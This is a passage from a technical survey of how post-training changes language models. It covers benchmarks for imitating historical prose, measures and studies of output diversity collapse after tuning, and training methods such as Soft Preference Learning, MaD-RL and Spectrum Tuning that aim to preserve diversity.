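| Average dating error | +30.2 years | +12.6 years |
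| Human authenticity | 32.6 | 32.1 |

The likelihood score got slightly worse, while generation and date fidelity improved greatly. In a validation study by Underwood and colleagues, each 10-point lead in generation raised the chance that a human reader preferred the better model's answer by about 5 percentage points, starting from 50%. At that rate, readers would prefer the tuned Talkie about 60% of the time. Much of its gain probably comes from following instructions. The base model picks the right missing phrase 39.5% of the time but writes an acceptable one only 1.5% of the time, so it has trouble with the task format and may still know the period well.

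Other tests contradict the serious loss that the fall in knowledge accuracy suggests. The knowledge score for free answers did not fall. *A Language Model from 1913* also reports a test in which models had to give the year of a historical event and add a correct detail. Talkie's success rate on events before its cutoff rose from 2.9% to 34.5% with tuning. Accuracy may have fallen because the correct options in *Chronologic* are often bare phrases such as "Duke of Anjou", and a model trained to converse in full sentences may give them a low probability.

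### How much date fidelity shows

The improvement in date fidelity is also ambiguous, because a model that ignores the date can score well. The classifier's reported error on real passages implies a typical spread of about 30 years if the errors follow a bell curve. On that assumption, a model that always wrote ordinary prose of 1880 would score about 90 on questions spread evenly from 1831 to 1930. Its prose would often be decades away from the given date, but the classifier is also often decades off when it dates real passages.

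Tuning may have moved Talkie towards such a default. Breen (2026), in *Are "Vintage LLMs" the start of a new humanistic field?*, asked the chat model 100 times what year it was, and the median answer was around 1860. He thinks the etiquette manuals and letter-writing guides shifted its conversational voice back towards the late Victorian period. The base model's answers in *Chronologic* sounded 30 years too modern on average, so an older default would have raised the chat model's score even if it responded no better to the date in the frame. The slope of estimated date against requested date, like the slope for genre, would distinguish an older default from a better response to the date.

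Commercial models show how far the style scores can diverge from each other and from substance:

| Model | Cloze | Generation | Knowledge | Date fidelity | Human authenticity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 35.0 | 26.0 | 65.0 | 19.6 | 5.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 65.6 | 44.0 | 68.9 | 65.8 | 11.9 |
| GPT-4.1, fine-tuned | 38.9 | 53.8 | 62.7 | 98.9 | 88.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 89.9 | 68.0 | 93.1 | 94.2 | 28.1 |
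| GPT-5.4, swapped frames | 83.7 | 54.3 | 85.9 | 91.0 | 26.9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 93.0 | 71.4 | 96.1 | 99.3 | 23.7 |

GPT-6 Astra's date fidelity of 99.3 means that the estimated dates of its texts were distributed around their targets almost as well as those of real texts. If its authenticity ranks were mostly too low, its authenticity score of 23.7 implies that its answers looked more authentic than only about 12% of comparable passages on average, compared with 50% for real passages. The score is not the percentage of answers that passed as human.

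Underwood and colleagues advise against giving the authenticity score much weight, because fine-tuning improves it easily. Talkie's low score is another reason for caution. Its base model was trained almost entirely on period text, but the authenticity classifier was trained partly on Talkie's imitations, so it may be detecting patterns specific to that model.

### Swapping the frames

The best evidence of responsiveness in *Chronologic* comes from swapping the frames among the questions given to GPT-5.4, so that a question about a fashion magazine might come with a frame for an engineering textbook. Only the frames changed, so a fall in scores shows that they affected the answers. The generation score fell from 68.0 to 54.3, which would correspond to readers preferring the answers with correct frames about 57% of the time. Cloze and knowledge scores fell by 6 to 7 points.

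This test resembles the author-swap test, but it changes the date, genre, nationality and author together. Some of the fall in scores could also come from frames that made no sense with their questions. Changing only the year in the frame, from 1850 to 1920, would isolate the effect of the date. GPT-5.4 scored higher on generation with the wrong frames than GPT-4.1 did with the right ones, so a high generation score depends heavily on general writing ability and clues in the question.

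Date fidelity fell only from 94.2 to 91.0. If the researchers kept each question's original date as the target, this small drop supports the calculation that the scale barely penalises a wrong date within the century. The experiment covered only one tuned model, so it does not show whether post-training makes a model more or less responsive to a frame.

### Style gained and substance lost

The fine-tuned GPT-4.1 had the most authentic style of any model in the benchmark. Underwood and colleagues trained it on only 340 examples from 160 period books, none of them used in the benchmark. Its average dating error fell from 27.5 years to 2.9, and its authenticity score rose from 11.9 to 88.4.

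The training also reduced cloze performance from 65.6 to 38.9, even though its examples included cloze questions. Knowledge fell by 6.2 points, within the margin of error. Generation rose by 9.8, slightly less than the 11 points at which human readers' preference becomes statistically significant. The model learned to sound like the period but got much worse at working out what a missing passage should say. The two style scores alone would have made the training look almost completely successful.

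Training on period text also helps when answers are scored by likelihood. Continued pretraining of Qwen2.5 7B on 119 books from 1875 to 1924, with a small share of instructions, raised its cloze accuracy from 8.6% to 36.2%, close to Talkie's, but lowered its knowledge score from 37.0% to 34.4%. The original 8.6% was well below chance because the model assigned higher probability to the modern-sounding wrong answers than to the real ones.

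### Whether the two paths measure different abilities

Underwood and colleagues argue that likelihood scores and free answers measure different things. A good likelihood score would show that a model reflects the probabilities that governed a period's writing, while a good free answer shows only that the model can produce one suitable response, perhaps after long reasoning. Tuning Talkie improved its writing but not its likelihood score, which supports their view. They also found that reasoning models could tell their own weak answers from the real ones with 71 to 84% accuracy, so a model can recognise a good answer that it failed to write.

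The contrast in scores is weaker evidence than it appears. The models that wrote best were closed and had no likelihood scores, so nobody knows how they would have done when scored that way. Modern language models also wrote many of the wrong options, which may make related models especially likely to choose them. Choosing among a few options is also an indirect test of whether a model's probabilities match a period's writing. A more direct test would measure both versions of Talkie's log-loss on new passages from the period, with the right and wrong dates in the prompt.

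Tuning worsened a second likelihood measure more than the first. *A Language Model from 1913* measures log-loss in bits per byte on short descriptions of historical events. For events before Talkie's cutoff, tuning raised the figure from 1.138 to 1.320, which makes a 100-byte description about 300,000 times less probable. Because the descriptions come from Wikipedia, this shows that tuning changed the model's predictions, but not that the model now predicts period prose worse.

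### Modern knowledge in tuning data

Even a model pretrained only on historical text can acquire modern traits during tuning. Levine and colleagues found that an earlier, smaller version of Talkie wrote in listicles after reinforcement learning, which they attribute to feedback from a modern AI. Removing modern facts from the tuning data does not solve this, because modern phrasing and assumptions about how an assistant should behave remain.

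*A Language Model from 1913* presents a stricter method for tuning TypewriterLM, a 7-billion-parameter model with a 1913 cutoff. Every training answer comes from a historical passage and can use only words from that passage, plus a short list of function words such as "the". The developers tuned one version on 287,860 such answers and another on 1,030. On events before 1914, the first version's log-loss was almost the same as the base model's (1.227 bits per byte against 1.235), but the second's rose to 1.958. The smaller dataset may have done more damage because training went through it 15 times instead of once.

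Tests for leaked facts are hard to interpret, because tuning makes a model better at stating facts it has already learned. Under a looser standard that does not require the year, Talkie showed knowledge of 0.3% of events after its cutoff before tuning and 0.9% afterwards, or about three events and nine. Its success on earlier events rose sixfold under the same standard, so the extra leaked facts may already have been in the base model. TypewriterLM's developers traced one of its leaks, an account of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, to a congressional journal in the pretraining data. The journal had passed their date filter because its first volume appeared in 1789.

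## Diversity of repeated outputs

Researchers can also sample many answers to the same prompt and measure how much they differ. Tuned models usually vary less than their base models, a drop researchers call diversity collapse. In an early measurement from 2023, Kirk and colleagues found that RLHF made a model's answers more alike, both for the same prompt and across different prompts.

### Four measures of variety

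Lexical diversity counts how many different word sequences appear in a set of outputs. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, use a version that corrects for length. If the outputs contain $T$ sequences of $n$ tokens, $U$ of them different, and the vocabulary has $V$ tokens, the score is

$$\text{EAD}_n=\frac{U}{V\left[1-\left(1-\frac1V\right)^T\right]}$$

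The denominator is the average number of different tokens in $T$ random draws from the vocabulary. The final score averages over sequences of one to five tokens and cannot exceed 1.

Embedding distance compares meanings. A separate network turns each output into a vector, called an embedding, and places texts with similar meanings close together. For $K$ outputs with embeddings $e_1,\dots,e_K$, the distance is 1 minus the average cosine similarity over all pairs:

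$$D=1-\frac{2}{K(K-1)}\sum_{i<j}\cos(e_i,e_j)$$

It is 0 if all the outputs mean the same thing and close to 1 if they are unrelated.

The Vendi score converts the same similarities into an effective number of different outputs. The researcher puts the cosines in a $K\times K$ matrix, divides it by $K$ and finds its eigenvalues $\lambda_i$:

$$\text{VS}=\exp\Bigl(-\sum_i\lambda_i\log\lambda_i\Bigr)$$

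The Vendi score is 1 for sixteen identical outputs and 16 for sixteen unrelated ones. If twelve outputs tell one story and four tell an unrelated one, the score is 1.75, compared with 2 for an even split. The Vendi score and the embedding distance use the same embeddings, so agreement between them is not independent evidence.

Yield is the number of distinct valid outputs in 100 samples. If 80 of the samples are valid but contain only 20 different answers, the yield is 20. Of the four measures, only yield depends on whether the outputs are valid.

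### Random words and the capital of France

A program that ignores its prompt and prints random words has zero conditionability, but its lexical diversity is nearly the highest possible because the formula uses random draws as its standard. A model asked 100 times for the capital of France should answer "Paris" every time, for a yield of 1, because more variety would make it worse at predicting reference books.

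Entropy makes the distinction exact. Let $C$ be the prompt and $Y$ the output:

$$I(Y;C)=H(Y)-H(Y\mid C)$$

$H(Y\mid C)$ is the variety of outputs for a single prompt, averaged over prompts, which is what most diversity tests try to measure. $H(Y)$ is the variety of all the outputs pooled. Their difference, the mutual information, is a form of responsiveness because it measures how strongly the output depends on the prompt. For the random words, the two entropies are equal, so the mutual information is zero. A model that correctly names the capitals of 100 equally likely countries has no variety within a prompt, but its mutual information is $\log 100$, about 4.6 nats. Mutual information does not measure fidelity, since a model that always swapped Paris and Rome would score the same.

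Kirk and colleagues found that RLHF reduced the variety of outputs both within and across prompts. If both entropies fell, the difference between them could have risen or fallen, so the result doesn't show whether RLHF made the model less responsive to the prompt.

Low variety is good evidence of a fault when the right amount of variety is known. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, the safest strategy is to play each move a third of the time. West and Potts found that tuned models became almost fully predictable in some states of such games, so an opponent could exploit them. Among the models they tested, those with better scores on common benchmarks tended to do worse on tasks that call for unpredictable output.

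### Similarity on open-ended requests

Most creative requests have no known target distribution. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) built Infinity-Chat, a dataset of about 26,000 real requests that allow many good answers. They sampled 50 answers from each model to each of 100 requests. In 79% of cases, the average cosine similarity between a model's answers exceeded 0.8. Answers from different models were also alike, with average similarities of 0.71 to 0.82.

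It is hard to know how much of this similarity counts as collapse, because two good descriptions of the same phone case will resemble each other however inventive their writers are. Jiang and colleagues report a similarity between 0.1 and 0.2 for randomly paired answers, but they note that this range only indicates the scale and is not a matched baseline.

*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) uses a more demanding baseline, built from pairs of answers to the same prompt that express different ideas. The median similarity of these pairs was 0.70 to 0.72, and 20 to 32% of them exceeded 0.8. Ordinary pairs from the original study exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so some convergence remains when measured against this baseline. Neither study collected human answers to the same requests, so neither can show whether the models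 vary less than people do.

The best-known example in the original study is a request for a metaphor about time. Jiang and colleagues described two visible clusters of answers, "time is a river" and "time is a weaver". Schaeffer and colleagues had a language model label what each answer compared time to, which avoids embeddings. In their own sample from 15 newer models, 80.5% of the answers compared time to a river, and the rest used many other images. In the answers that Jiang and colleagues shared from 43 models, 90.2% did. Time was one of the least varied of the twelve topics Schaeffer and colleagues tried, so it exaggerates how uniform the models' metaphors generally are.

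### Olmo 3 before and after tuning

Karouzos and colleagues sampled 16 outputs per prompt from matched 7-billion-parameter versions of Olmo 3, on 15 tasks ranging from school mathematics to fiction. For models that reason before answering, they compared only the final answers. The table lists the base model's figure first, then the finished reasoning model's.

| Task | Embedding distance | Vendi score | Lexical diversity |
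|---|---|---|---|
| Stories | 0.54 → 0.20 | 6.9 → 2.6 | 0.23 → 0.80 |
| Contested questions | 0.41 → 0.09 | 4.6 → 1.6 | 0.24 → 0.74 |
| News summaries (XSum) | 0.45 → 0.09 | 5.2 → 1.6 | 0.67 → 0.59 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 0.17 → 0.05 | 2.1 → 1.3 | 0.45 → 0.32 |
| Average of all 15 tasks | 0.32 → 0.12 | 3.4 → 1.8 | 0.42 → 0.58 |

The ordinary chat model ended up at almost the same averages, with an embedding distance of 0.11. The two models differed in how much each stage of training contributed.

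Lexical diversity rose on ten of the 15 tasks while embedding distance fell on all of them. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that tuned models express the same content in varied wording. That is probably right in part, but the lexical score pools word sequences from a set of outputs, so repetition within a single output also lowers it. Base models sometimes get stuck repeating a sentence, especially at low temperatures, and the researchers sampled at a temperature of 0.6. The base model's lexical score of 0.23 on stories may reflect this repetition more than a poor vocabulary.

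A third kind of measurement shows a smaller loss of diversity in the stories. A classifier judged whether sentences from different outputs implied each other, were unrelated or contradicted each other. On a scale where 1 means unrelated and higher values mean contradictory, the base model scored 1.16 and the reasoning model 1.12. The reasoning model's stories still described different events, even though their embeddings had moved much closer together.

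The tuned model's stories were less varied than the base model's, but GPT-4.1 mini preferred them 97% of the time. If many of the base model's stories were incoherent or off the subject, some of their variety was worth little. Stories have no correct answer to check against, so there is no clean way to exclude the failures when measuring variety.

### Variety among errors and among correct answers

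For the six tasks with checkable answers, Karouzos and colleagues calculated the embedding distance twice, first over all outputs and then over only the correct ones. A model that solves a problem by the same method every time, but makes a different mistake in half its attempts, would look varied across all outputs and uniform across the correct ones. Training that removed only the mistakes would lower the first distance and leave the second unchanged.

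The next table compares the base model with the finished chat model. The third column, calculated from the averages in the first two, shows how much of the fall in overall distance remains when only correct answers count. The last column gives the shares that Karouzos and colleagues report.

| Task | All outputs | Correct outputs | Share, from these averages | Reported share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
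| Instructions with checkable constraints (IFEval) | 0.349 → 0.154 | 0.333 → 0.155 | 91% | 83% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 0.172 → 0.078 | 0.135 → 0.074 | 65% | 57–64% |
| Short programs (MBPP) | 0.291 → 0.069 | 0.196 → 0.058 | 62% | 38% |
| Short programs (HumanEval) | 0.411 → 0.093 | 0.123 → 0.091 | 10% | under 10% |

The range for mathematics covers three benchmarks. For MBPP, the direct calculation gives a much higher share than the reported share, but both methods rank the tasks in the same order. On IFEval, most of the lost variety was among answers that met the constraints, so the model's range of valid answers did narrow. On HumanEval, nearly all of the lost variety was among programs that did not work.

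The comparison of correct answers is also biased towards easy problems. It requires at least two correct outputs to a prompt, and the base model seldom solved a HumanEval problem, so its figure of 0.123 comes mostly from the few problems that were easiest for it. These may have only one obvious solution. Comparing the models only on problems that both solved at least twice would remove this bias.

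Variety among errors can be useful. On GSM8K, the base model's first answer was right 56% of the time, but the most common of its 16 answers was right 80% of the time, because its mistakes were scattered and its correct answers agreed. The reasoning model gained only 0.4 points from taking the most common answer. It was already right 93% of the time, and its 16 answers were nearly identical.

### Suppressing the reasoning

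Reasoning before answering might itself force a model towards one conclusion. To test this, Karouzos and colleagues started the reasoning model's reply with an empty reasoning block, so that it answered directly. They report that this restored no diversity and conclude that the collapse in diversity is in the weights, not the output format.

Their results support this on most tasks. On GSM8K, suppressing the reasoning lowered accuracy by 18 points but barely changed the embedding distance (from 0.051 to 0.052). On stories, it raised the distance only from 0.199 to 0.245, far below the base model's 0.540. Summaries are a clear exception. For summaries of Reddit posts, suppressing the reasoning raised the distance from 0.161 to 0.323, closing 84% of the gap to the base model's 0.353. For news articles, it closed 69% of the gap on one set and 21% on the other.

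The extra variety may consist largely of bad summaries. A language model judged the reasoning model's summaries of Reddit posts better than the human reference 38% of the time when the reasoning model had reasoned first, but only 12.5% of the time when it hadn't, compared with 26% for the base model. Summaries have no answer key, so this can't be checked by separating errors from correct answers. The experiment also tested only one change of format, and including examples of varied answers in the prompt might have restored more variety.

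### The trade-off between validity and diversity

Sorensen and colleagues tested the effect of examples on 22 tasks that have many valid answers and a program to check them. They sampled 100 outputs per task from the same three matched pairs as in their steerability tests, and counted outputs as duplicates only if their text was identical. The table shows the average yield.

| Prompt | Base models | Tuned models |
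|---|---|---|
| Description of the task | 5.8 | 11.7 |
| Three examples | 37.2 | 21.5 |
| Description and three examples | 44.2 | 20.7 |

With only a description, the base models' outputs were varied but mostly invalid. The tuned models' outputs were valid more than 70% of the time but very repetitive. Llama averaged 24 distinct valid answers, while Gemma and Qwen averaged five or six. Giving the base models three examples made their outputs valid often enough that their variety produced more distinct valid answers. Adding a description to the examples raised the base models' number of distinct valid answers by another 7 but didn't change the tuned models' number.

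So which model is more useful depends on how well the prompt specifies the task. The base models' low score with a description alone is partly a failure of conditioning, since the description should have been enough for them to infer what kind of text came next. If researchers had tested only that prompt, tuning would have seemed to double the number of usable answers.

Human judgements agree with the result for examples. Annotators judged whether Gemma's answers to two sets of 100 open-ended requests were valid, and a separate model identified answers with much the same meaning. On both sets, the tuned model had a significantly lower yield than the base model with four example exchanges in its prompt, even though more of the tuned model's answers were valid.

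Yield is still a poor measure of fidelity. A loaded die that lands on six 70% of the time and on each other face 6% of the time will show all six faces in 100 rolls about 99% of the time, giving it a yield of 6, the same as a fair die's. Where real frequencies exist, as with opinion surveys, a distance from those frequencies is a better measure.

### Ten answers to one question

*The Alignment Tax* (Liu, 2026) reports one of the largest gaps in diversity between matched base and tuned models. Liu sampled ten answers per question from the base and tuned versions of Qwen3 14B, using 200 questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark about common misconceptions. Answers that shared enough pairs of adjacent letters were grouped together. All ten answers fell into one group on 1.0% of questions for the base model and 28.5% for the tuned model. The average number of groups per question was 9.3 for the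 base model and 3.6 for the tuned model.

Some of this gap comes from the 40-token limit on answers. On a smaller set of 50 questions, the tuned model's answers fell into a single group for 32% of questions at 40 tokens but 8% at 200 tokens, where they averaged 8.3 groups per question. Longer answers have more room to differ in wording, so the letter-based measure separates them even when they agree. On the full benchmark of 790 questions, an embedding-based measure found less diversity, placing all answers in a single group for 79% of questions, compared with 40% for the letter-based measure.

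The effect also varied greatly between models, so the Qwen figure is a poor guide to the effect of tuning in general. For tuned models from the Llama, Mistral and Tulu families, the answers formed a single group on 0.5 to 5.5% of the same 200 questions.

Many TruthfulQA questions have one right answer, so they are more like asking for the capital of France than asking for a story. For example, when asked what happens if you eat watermelon seeds, the tuned model answered all ten times that they pass harmlessly through the body. A model that predicts the text of health websites should mostly write that too. Liu has a different concern, which is that many methods for detecting errors rely on disagreement between samples. These methods can't detect an error if the model gives the same answer ten times whether it is right or wrong.

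### The argument that convergence is latent

*Is Convergence Inevitable?* (Fortier, Chen and West, 2026) argues that models learn this uniformity in pretraining and that tuning only reveals or strengthens it. If so, the comparisons above of outputs before and after tuning do not show where the uniformity originates, and changes to post-training alone may not restore variety.

They started from the observation that models already give very similar answers to the Infinity-Chat requests when SFT ends, before any preference training. To find out what SFT adds, they fine-tuned the base version of Llama 3.1 8B on about 950 ordinary instruction examples plus 30 metaphors. None of the 30 metaphors was about time, nostalgia, doubt, language or hope, the five topics they then tested. On average, the model's most common image for a topic still appeared in 39% of 100 samples. These images included a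 river for time, a photograph for nostalgia and a shadow for doubt.

Fortier and colleagues then added one metaphor per topic to the training data. When the metaphor was already the model's favourite, it rose to between 48 and 92% of the samples. When it was the model's sixth most common, it reached only 1 to 12%. When it compared the topic to food, as in "time is a sandwich", the model never used it. They conclude that SFT can amplify a preference but can't introduce one.

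The last experiment used base models with no tuning. A bare prompt, "Here is a metaphor about time: time is", produced varied metaphors, including a worm and a rubber band. When the researchers put "Sure! Happy to help." in front of it, Llama 3.1 compared time to a river in 87% of samples. Olmo 3 compared it to a thief in 85%, and Qwen3 did so in 76%. Outputs on other topics converged less, and no single image of hope exceeded 34%.

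These experiments show that a base model can produce the metaphors an assistant uses most, and that a small amount of SFT is enough to make them common. Reward training therefore probably doesn't create the uniformity from nothing.

But conditioning on "Sure! Happy to help." gives the model strong evidence that an assistant wrote the text, so a good predictor should continue as assistants do. If assistants usually compare time to a river, an accurate predictor will usually do so too. This doesn't show that the base model's predictions lack diversity for other sources, just as continuing "your obedient" with "servant" doesn't show that a model has lost its vocabulary. The base models' midtraining data may also have included a good deal of assistant text.

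The best evidence for this reading is the paper's prompt variations. The researchers gave a base model three example metaphors before asking for one about time, and changed how conventional the examples were.

| Examples in the prompt | River | Thief | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common metaphors | 82% | 17% | 1% |
| Less conventional metaphors | 27% | 2% | 71% |
| One common, one less conventional, one implausible | 64% | 15% | 21% |

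After less conventional examples, the model used 26 other images, none in more than 16% of samples. A conditionable model should continue a list of clichés with another cliché and respond to fresher metaphors with more variety. The base model's outputs converge on some prompts, but they vary more when the prompt suggests a more original writer.

SFT can introduce a preference. Fortier and colleagues found that the model learned to call time a sandwich once the example appeared five to seven times in the training data. They consider even one copy a strong intervention, because most requests on which models converge never appear in the tuning data. Still, commercial datasets contain far more examples than theirs, and a stylistic habit can recur in thousands of answers on different subjects.

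The favourite images changed with tuning. Under the assistant prompt, the base Llama most often called nostalgia a time machine, language a bridge and hope a light. After SFT, it most often called them a photograph, a map and a compass. Only time and doubt kept the same image, so tuning did more than uncover a fixed preference. Fortier and colleagues suggest that base models may hold several sets of associations and that different prompts or training data bring out different ones.

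That suggestion is close to the reweighting hypothesis, which holds that pretraining supplies a source that writes stock metaphors along with many that do not, and that tuning makes the stock source the default. The uniformity would then be latent in the base model only in the sense that everything the model can predict is. Tuning would still be why a plain request now usually gets a river metaphor.

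The argument leaves open whether a tuned model can still use the other sources. A direct test would prompt a base model and its tuned version with the less conventional examples and compare how far the share of outputs about rivers falls in each. If it fell from about 80% to 30% in both, tuning would have changed the default but preserved the response to the prompt. If the tuned model kept writing about rivers, it would have lost conditionability as well as variety. Schaeffer and colleagues found that changing the prompt reliably raised the diversity of tuned models' answers, which hints at the first outcome.

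## Which tuning methods preserve the most

Most alternatives to ordinary post-training have results on only one or two of the tests covered so far, and their baselines differ, so they can't be ranked overall. The best results come from methods that train a model to give high probability to what real people wrote or chose. On the tests available, these methods usually match or beat the base model, but they don't produce a good assistant.

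### Where Olmo 3 loses its diversity

Among standard recipes, Olmo 3 provides the most detailed evidence because its developers released the model after every stage. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* reports how much each stage changed the embedding distance between a model's answers, as a percentage of the base model's distance, averaged over 15 tasks.

| Olmo 3 7B | SFT | DPO | RL | Diversity retained |
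|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think (reasoning model) | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct (chat model) | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero (RL applied directly to the base) | | | −7 | 93% |

Think and Instruct went through the same sequence of methods but lost diversity at different stages. Karouzos and colleagues attribute this to the breadth of the training data. Think's SFT used about 2.3 million worked solutions from only two teacher models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. Instruct's SFT used about 2.2 million examples from a wider range of sources, without reasoning traces. Think's SFT reduced diversity on all 15 tasks, which suggests that the model learned the uniform style of its two teachers and not just fixed answers to particular prompts.

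However, Instruct's SFT started from the Think SFT model, so the −38 combines two rounds of training. The first round cut diversity to 38% of the base model's, and the second raised it to 62%. SFT on broad data can evidently restore some diversity, but perhaps any new dataset would have done so in a model that had already narrowed, and dropping the reasoning traces may also have helped. Isolating the effect of breadth would require SFT runs from the same base that differ only in the number of teachers.

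DPO also reduced diversity more in Instruct than in Think. Karouzos and colleagues explain that Think had little diversity left to lose. That accounts for only part of the difference, because Think also lost a smaller share of its remaining diversity, about 11% compared with 37% for Instruct. The two models were also trained on different preference pairs.

The 93% for RL-Zero is high, but these models had also learned much less. Their first answers to school mathematics problems were right 49 to 61% of the time, compared with 56% for the base model and 93% for Think. A judge preferred their stories to the base model's only about half the time. In the Instruct line, where RL was the last training stage, it removed 37% of the base model's diversity on the same mathematics problems. A fair comparison would measure how much diversity each method loses for the same gain in quality.

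### Learning from the model's own answers

RL-Zero might also have kept its diversity because RL is on-policy, meaning the model learns from answers it has just written. SFT is usually off-policy, since people or other models wrote the answers. *RL's Razor* (2025) found that on-policy methods reached the same performance on a new task with a much smaller KL divergence from the original model. That divergence, measured on the new task, predicted how much the model forgot on other tasks.

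*Retaining by Doing* (2025) tried to separate the effect of the training answers' source from that of the training algorithm. SFT on answers from the initial model did not prevent forgetting well enough, but regenerating the answers at every epoch reduced it substantially. If that holds generally, developers could get much of RL's benefit from a more efficient method.

*On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* (2026) reports contrary evidence from distillation, in which a student model learns to match a teacher's token probabilities. At equal learning rates, off-policy distillation caused modestly less forgetting than on-policy distillation in nearly every comparison. The learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, had a much larger effect. With forward KL, lowering it prevented most of the forgetting while keeping similar accuracy on the trained task. Earlier comparisons of SFT and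 RL may therefore have attributed some of the effect of smaller steps to on-policy data. However, distillation gives the student a target for every token, so the result may not apply to RL with one reward per answer.

All three studies define forgetting as worse performance on other tasks, which is weak evidence about conditionability.

Long RL runs may narrow a model even if each step is small. *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms* (2026) treats each step of RL as moving the model towards a target distribution. It argues that sampling noise in these steps does not vanish as the target gets closer to the current model, so it can accumulate until the target loses its variety. In its experiments, models trained for 20 epochs without a KL penalty did better on problems like those in the training set, but their accuracy collapsed on much harder ones.

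A cruder way to stay close to the base model is to average its weights with the tuned model's. In the Qwen2.5 experiment, the averaged model was much closer to the target distributions than the tuned model, but still further from them than the base.

### Preference training with an entropy bonus

Some researchers change the preference objective itself. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, start from the fact that the usual KL penalty does two jobs:

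$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p_0)=H(q,p_0)-H(q)$$

The cross-entropy $H(q,p_0)$ is high when the tuned model $q$ writes text that the original model $p_0$ finds improbable. The entropy $H(q)$ is high when the tuned model's output is varied. Ordinary training gives both terms the same weight. Their method, Soft Preference Learning, gives the entropy a weight $a$ and the cross-entropy a weight $b$, and the optimum becomes

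$$q^*(x)\propto p_0(x)^{b/a}\,e^{r(x)/a}.$$

Suppose 80% of raters prefer one answer to another, and the original model gives both the same probability. The standard reward model then makes $e^{r}$ four times as large for the preferred answer. With $a=b=0.1$, a typical setting, the preferred answer is $4^{10}$, or about a million, times as likely as the other at the optimum. With $a=1$, it is four times as likely, which matches the raters' 80/20 split.

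The exponent $b/a$ is bad for conditionability, though. If the original model gives one text 100 times the probability of another and both have the same reward, the ratio falls to 10 when $a$ is twice $b$, and to 1.6 when $a=1$ and $b=0.1$. The method gains variety partly by flattening the original model's predictions. That may help with stories, but if a letter should almost certainly end "your obedient servant", that ending should keep its high probability. Setting $a=b=1$ would keep the original proportions, but that is just ordinary training with a much stronger penalty.

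Slocum and colleagues got the best results from intermediate settings. Soft Preference Learning, their method, gave a better trade-off between quality and diversity than DPO sampled at higher temperatures, for all nine pairings of three quality measures with three diversity measures. On two tests of factual knowledge, it was also better calibrated than the SFT model it started from, whereas DPO made calibration worse. Slocum and colleagues did not measure log-loss on human text or test imitation of an author or a period. Calibration on facts also doesn't show whether a model can predict people, who are often wrong.

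Another approach directly rewards differences between answers. *Post-training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses* (2025) criticises an earlier extension of DPO, which trains on the most diverse of the high-scoring answers, for measuring diversity by surface features such as word counts. The paper's own method optimises quality and diversity together. But a general reward for variety encourages varied answers even when the source varies little, so the model could become more diverse and worse at predicting the source.

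### Training towards a chosen mix

A developer can instead specify how often each kind of answer should appear. Dierking and colleagues add a penalty to RLHF for straying from a target mix of perspectives. Let $p_s$ be the share of answers that express perspective $s$ at the ordinary RLHF optimum, and $t_s$ the target share. The new optimum has shares proportional to

$$p_s^{\,1-w}\,t_s^{\,w},$$

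where $w$ runs from 0 to 1 as the penalty gets stronger. If RLHF alone gives a split of 99 to 1 and the target is even, $w=0.5$ gives about 91 to 9.

They prove that the penalty changes only each perspective's share of the answers. Within each perspective, the distribution of answers stays as RLHF left it, so if RLHF has reduced one side's case to a single stock argument, that remains the only argument. The practical version also pools answers to many prompts before comparing them with the target, so a model could meet a target of an even split by always taking one side on half the questions and the other side on the rest.

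In a preliminary test on Llama 3 8B, the method brought the mix closer to its target in two settings, while the model still learned to favour the rewarded view on a different topic. Dierking and colleagues leave open whether the method preserves steerability. Their separate training on recognition questions restored steerability, but only after ordinary tuning had damaged it.

*MaD-RL* (Kulkarni, Vepuri and colleagues, 2026) turns several measures of distance from a target distribution into rewards. For each prompt, the model writes a group of answers, a program sorts them into categories, and answers in underused categories get higher rewards. If $t$ is a category's target share and $\hat p$ is its share of the group, the reward is $t-\hat p$ for squared distance and $t/\hat p-1$ for forward KL. Suppose 12 of 16 solutions are in Chinese, one is in each of four other languages, and the target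 is 20% for each language. The squared-distance reward is −0.55 for a Chinese solution and +0.14 for any other. The forward KL rewards are −0.73 and +2.2, so forward KL favors rare categories much more strongly.

Training Qwen3 4B only for correct answers made it drift towards Chinese on one set of mathematics problems and Spanish on another, although it had started with a nearly even mix of languages. Adding a reward for matching a target distribution of languages moved the mix towards that target. On uneven targets, rewards based on KL or Jensen–Shannon divergence brought the mix closer to the target than the reward based on squared distance.

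A category that never appears in the group cannot receive any reward, so Kulkarni and colleagues first had to use SFT to make the model write in all five languages. Their targets were the same for every prompt, and none came from human data. The experiments therefore show that training can teach a model a chosen distribution, but not that the distribution will change correctly when the prompt describes a different source.

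### Forward KL as an objective and as a penalty

Forward KL seems well suited to countering collapse because it is mass-covering, but it requires samples from the target distribution. In RL, the target is usually an ideal distribution over good answers that nobody can sample from directly. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) therefore approximates forward KL within each group of sampled answers, aiming to keep a variety of reasoning methods.

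Forward KL can also replace the usual penalty for moving away from the original model. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) proves that this doesn't prevent collapse when the differences in reward are large. Suppose the best-rewarded way of solving a problem has share $s_0$ in the original model, every other way earns at least $\Delta$ less reward, and the penalty has strength $b$. The combined share of the other ways after training is then at most

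$$\frac{b\,(1-s_0)}{\Delta}.$$

With a forward-KL penalty and $s_0=0.2$, $\Delta=0.5$ and $b=0.01$, the alternatives' share falls from 80% to at most 1.6%. With the same numbers, the usual reverse-KL penalty would multiply the odds against them by at least $e^{50}$, leaving practically nothing. So forward KL preserves the alternatives much better, but most of the variety still disappears.

If the target is human behaviour, the samples already exist, and ordinary SFT on them minimises forward KL.

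### Spectrum Tuning

Spectrum Tuning, which Sorensen and colleagues developed alongside Spectrum Suite, is SFT of this kind. It starts from a base model and builds each training sequence as follows.

1. Choose one source, such as a survey respondent or a biased coin, and collect many of its outputs, with the question or other input for each where there is one.
2. Put the outputs in random order, so that the order carries no information.
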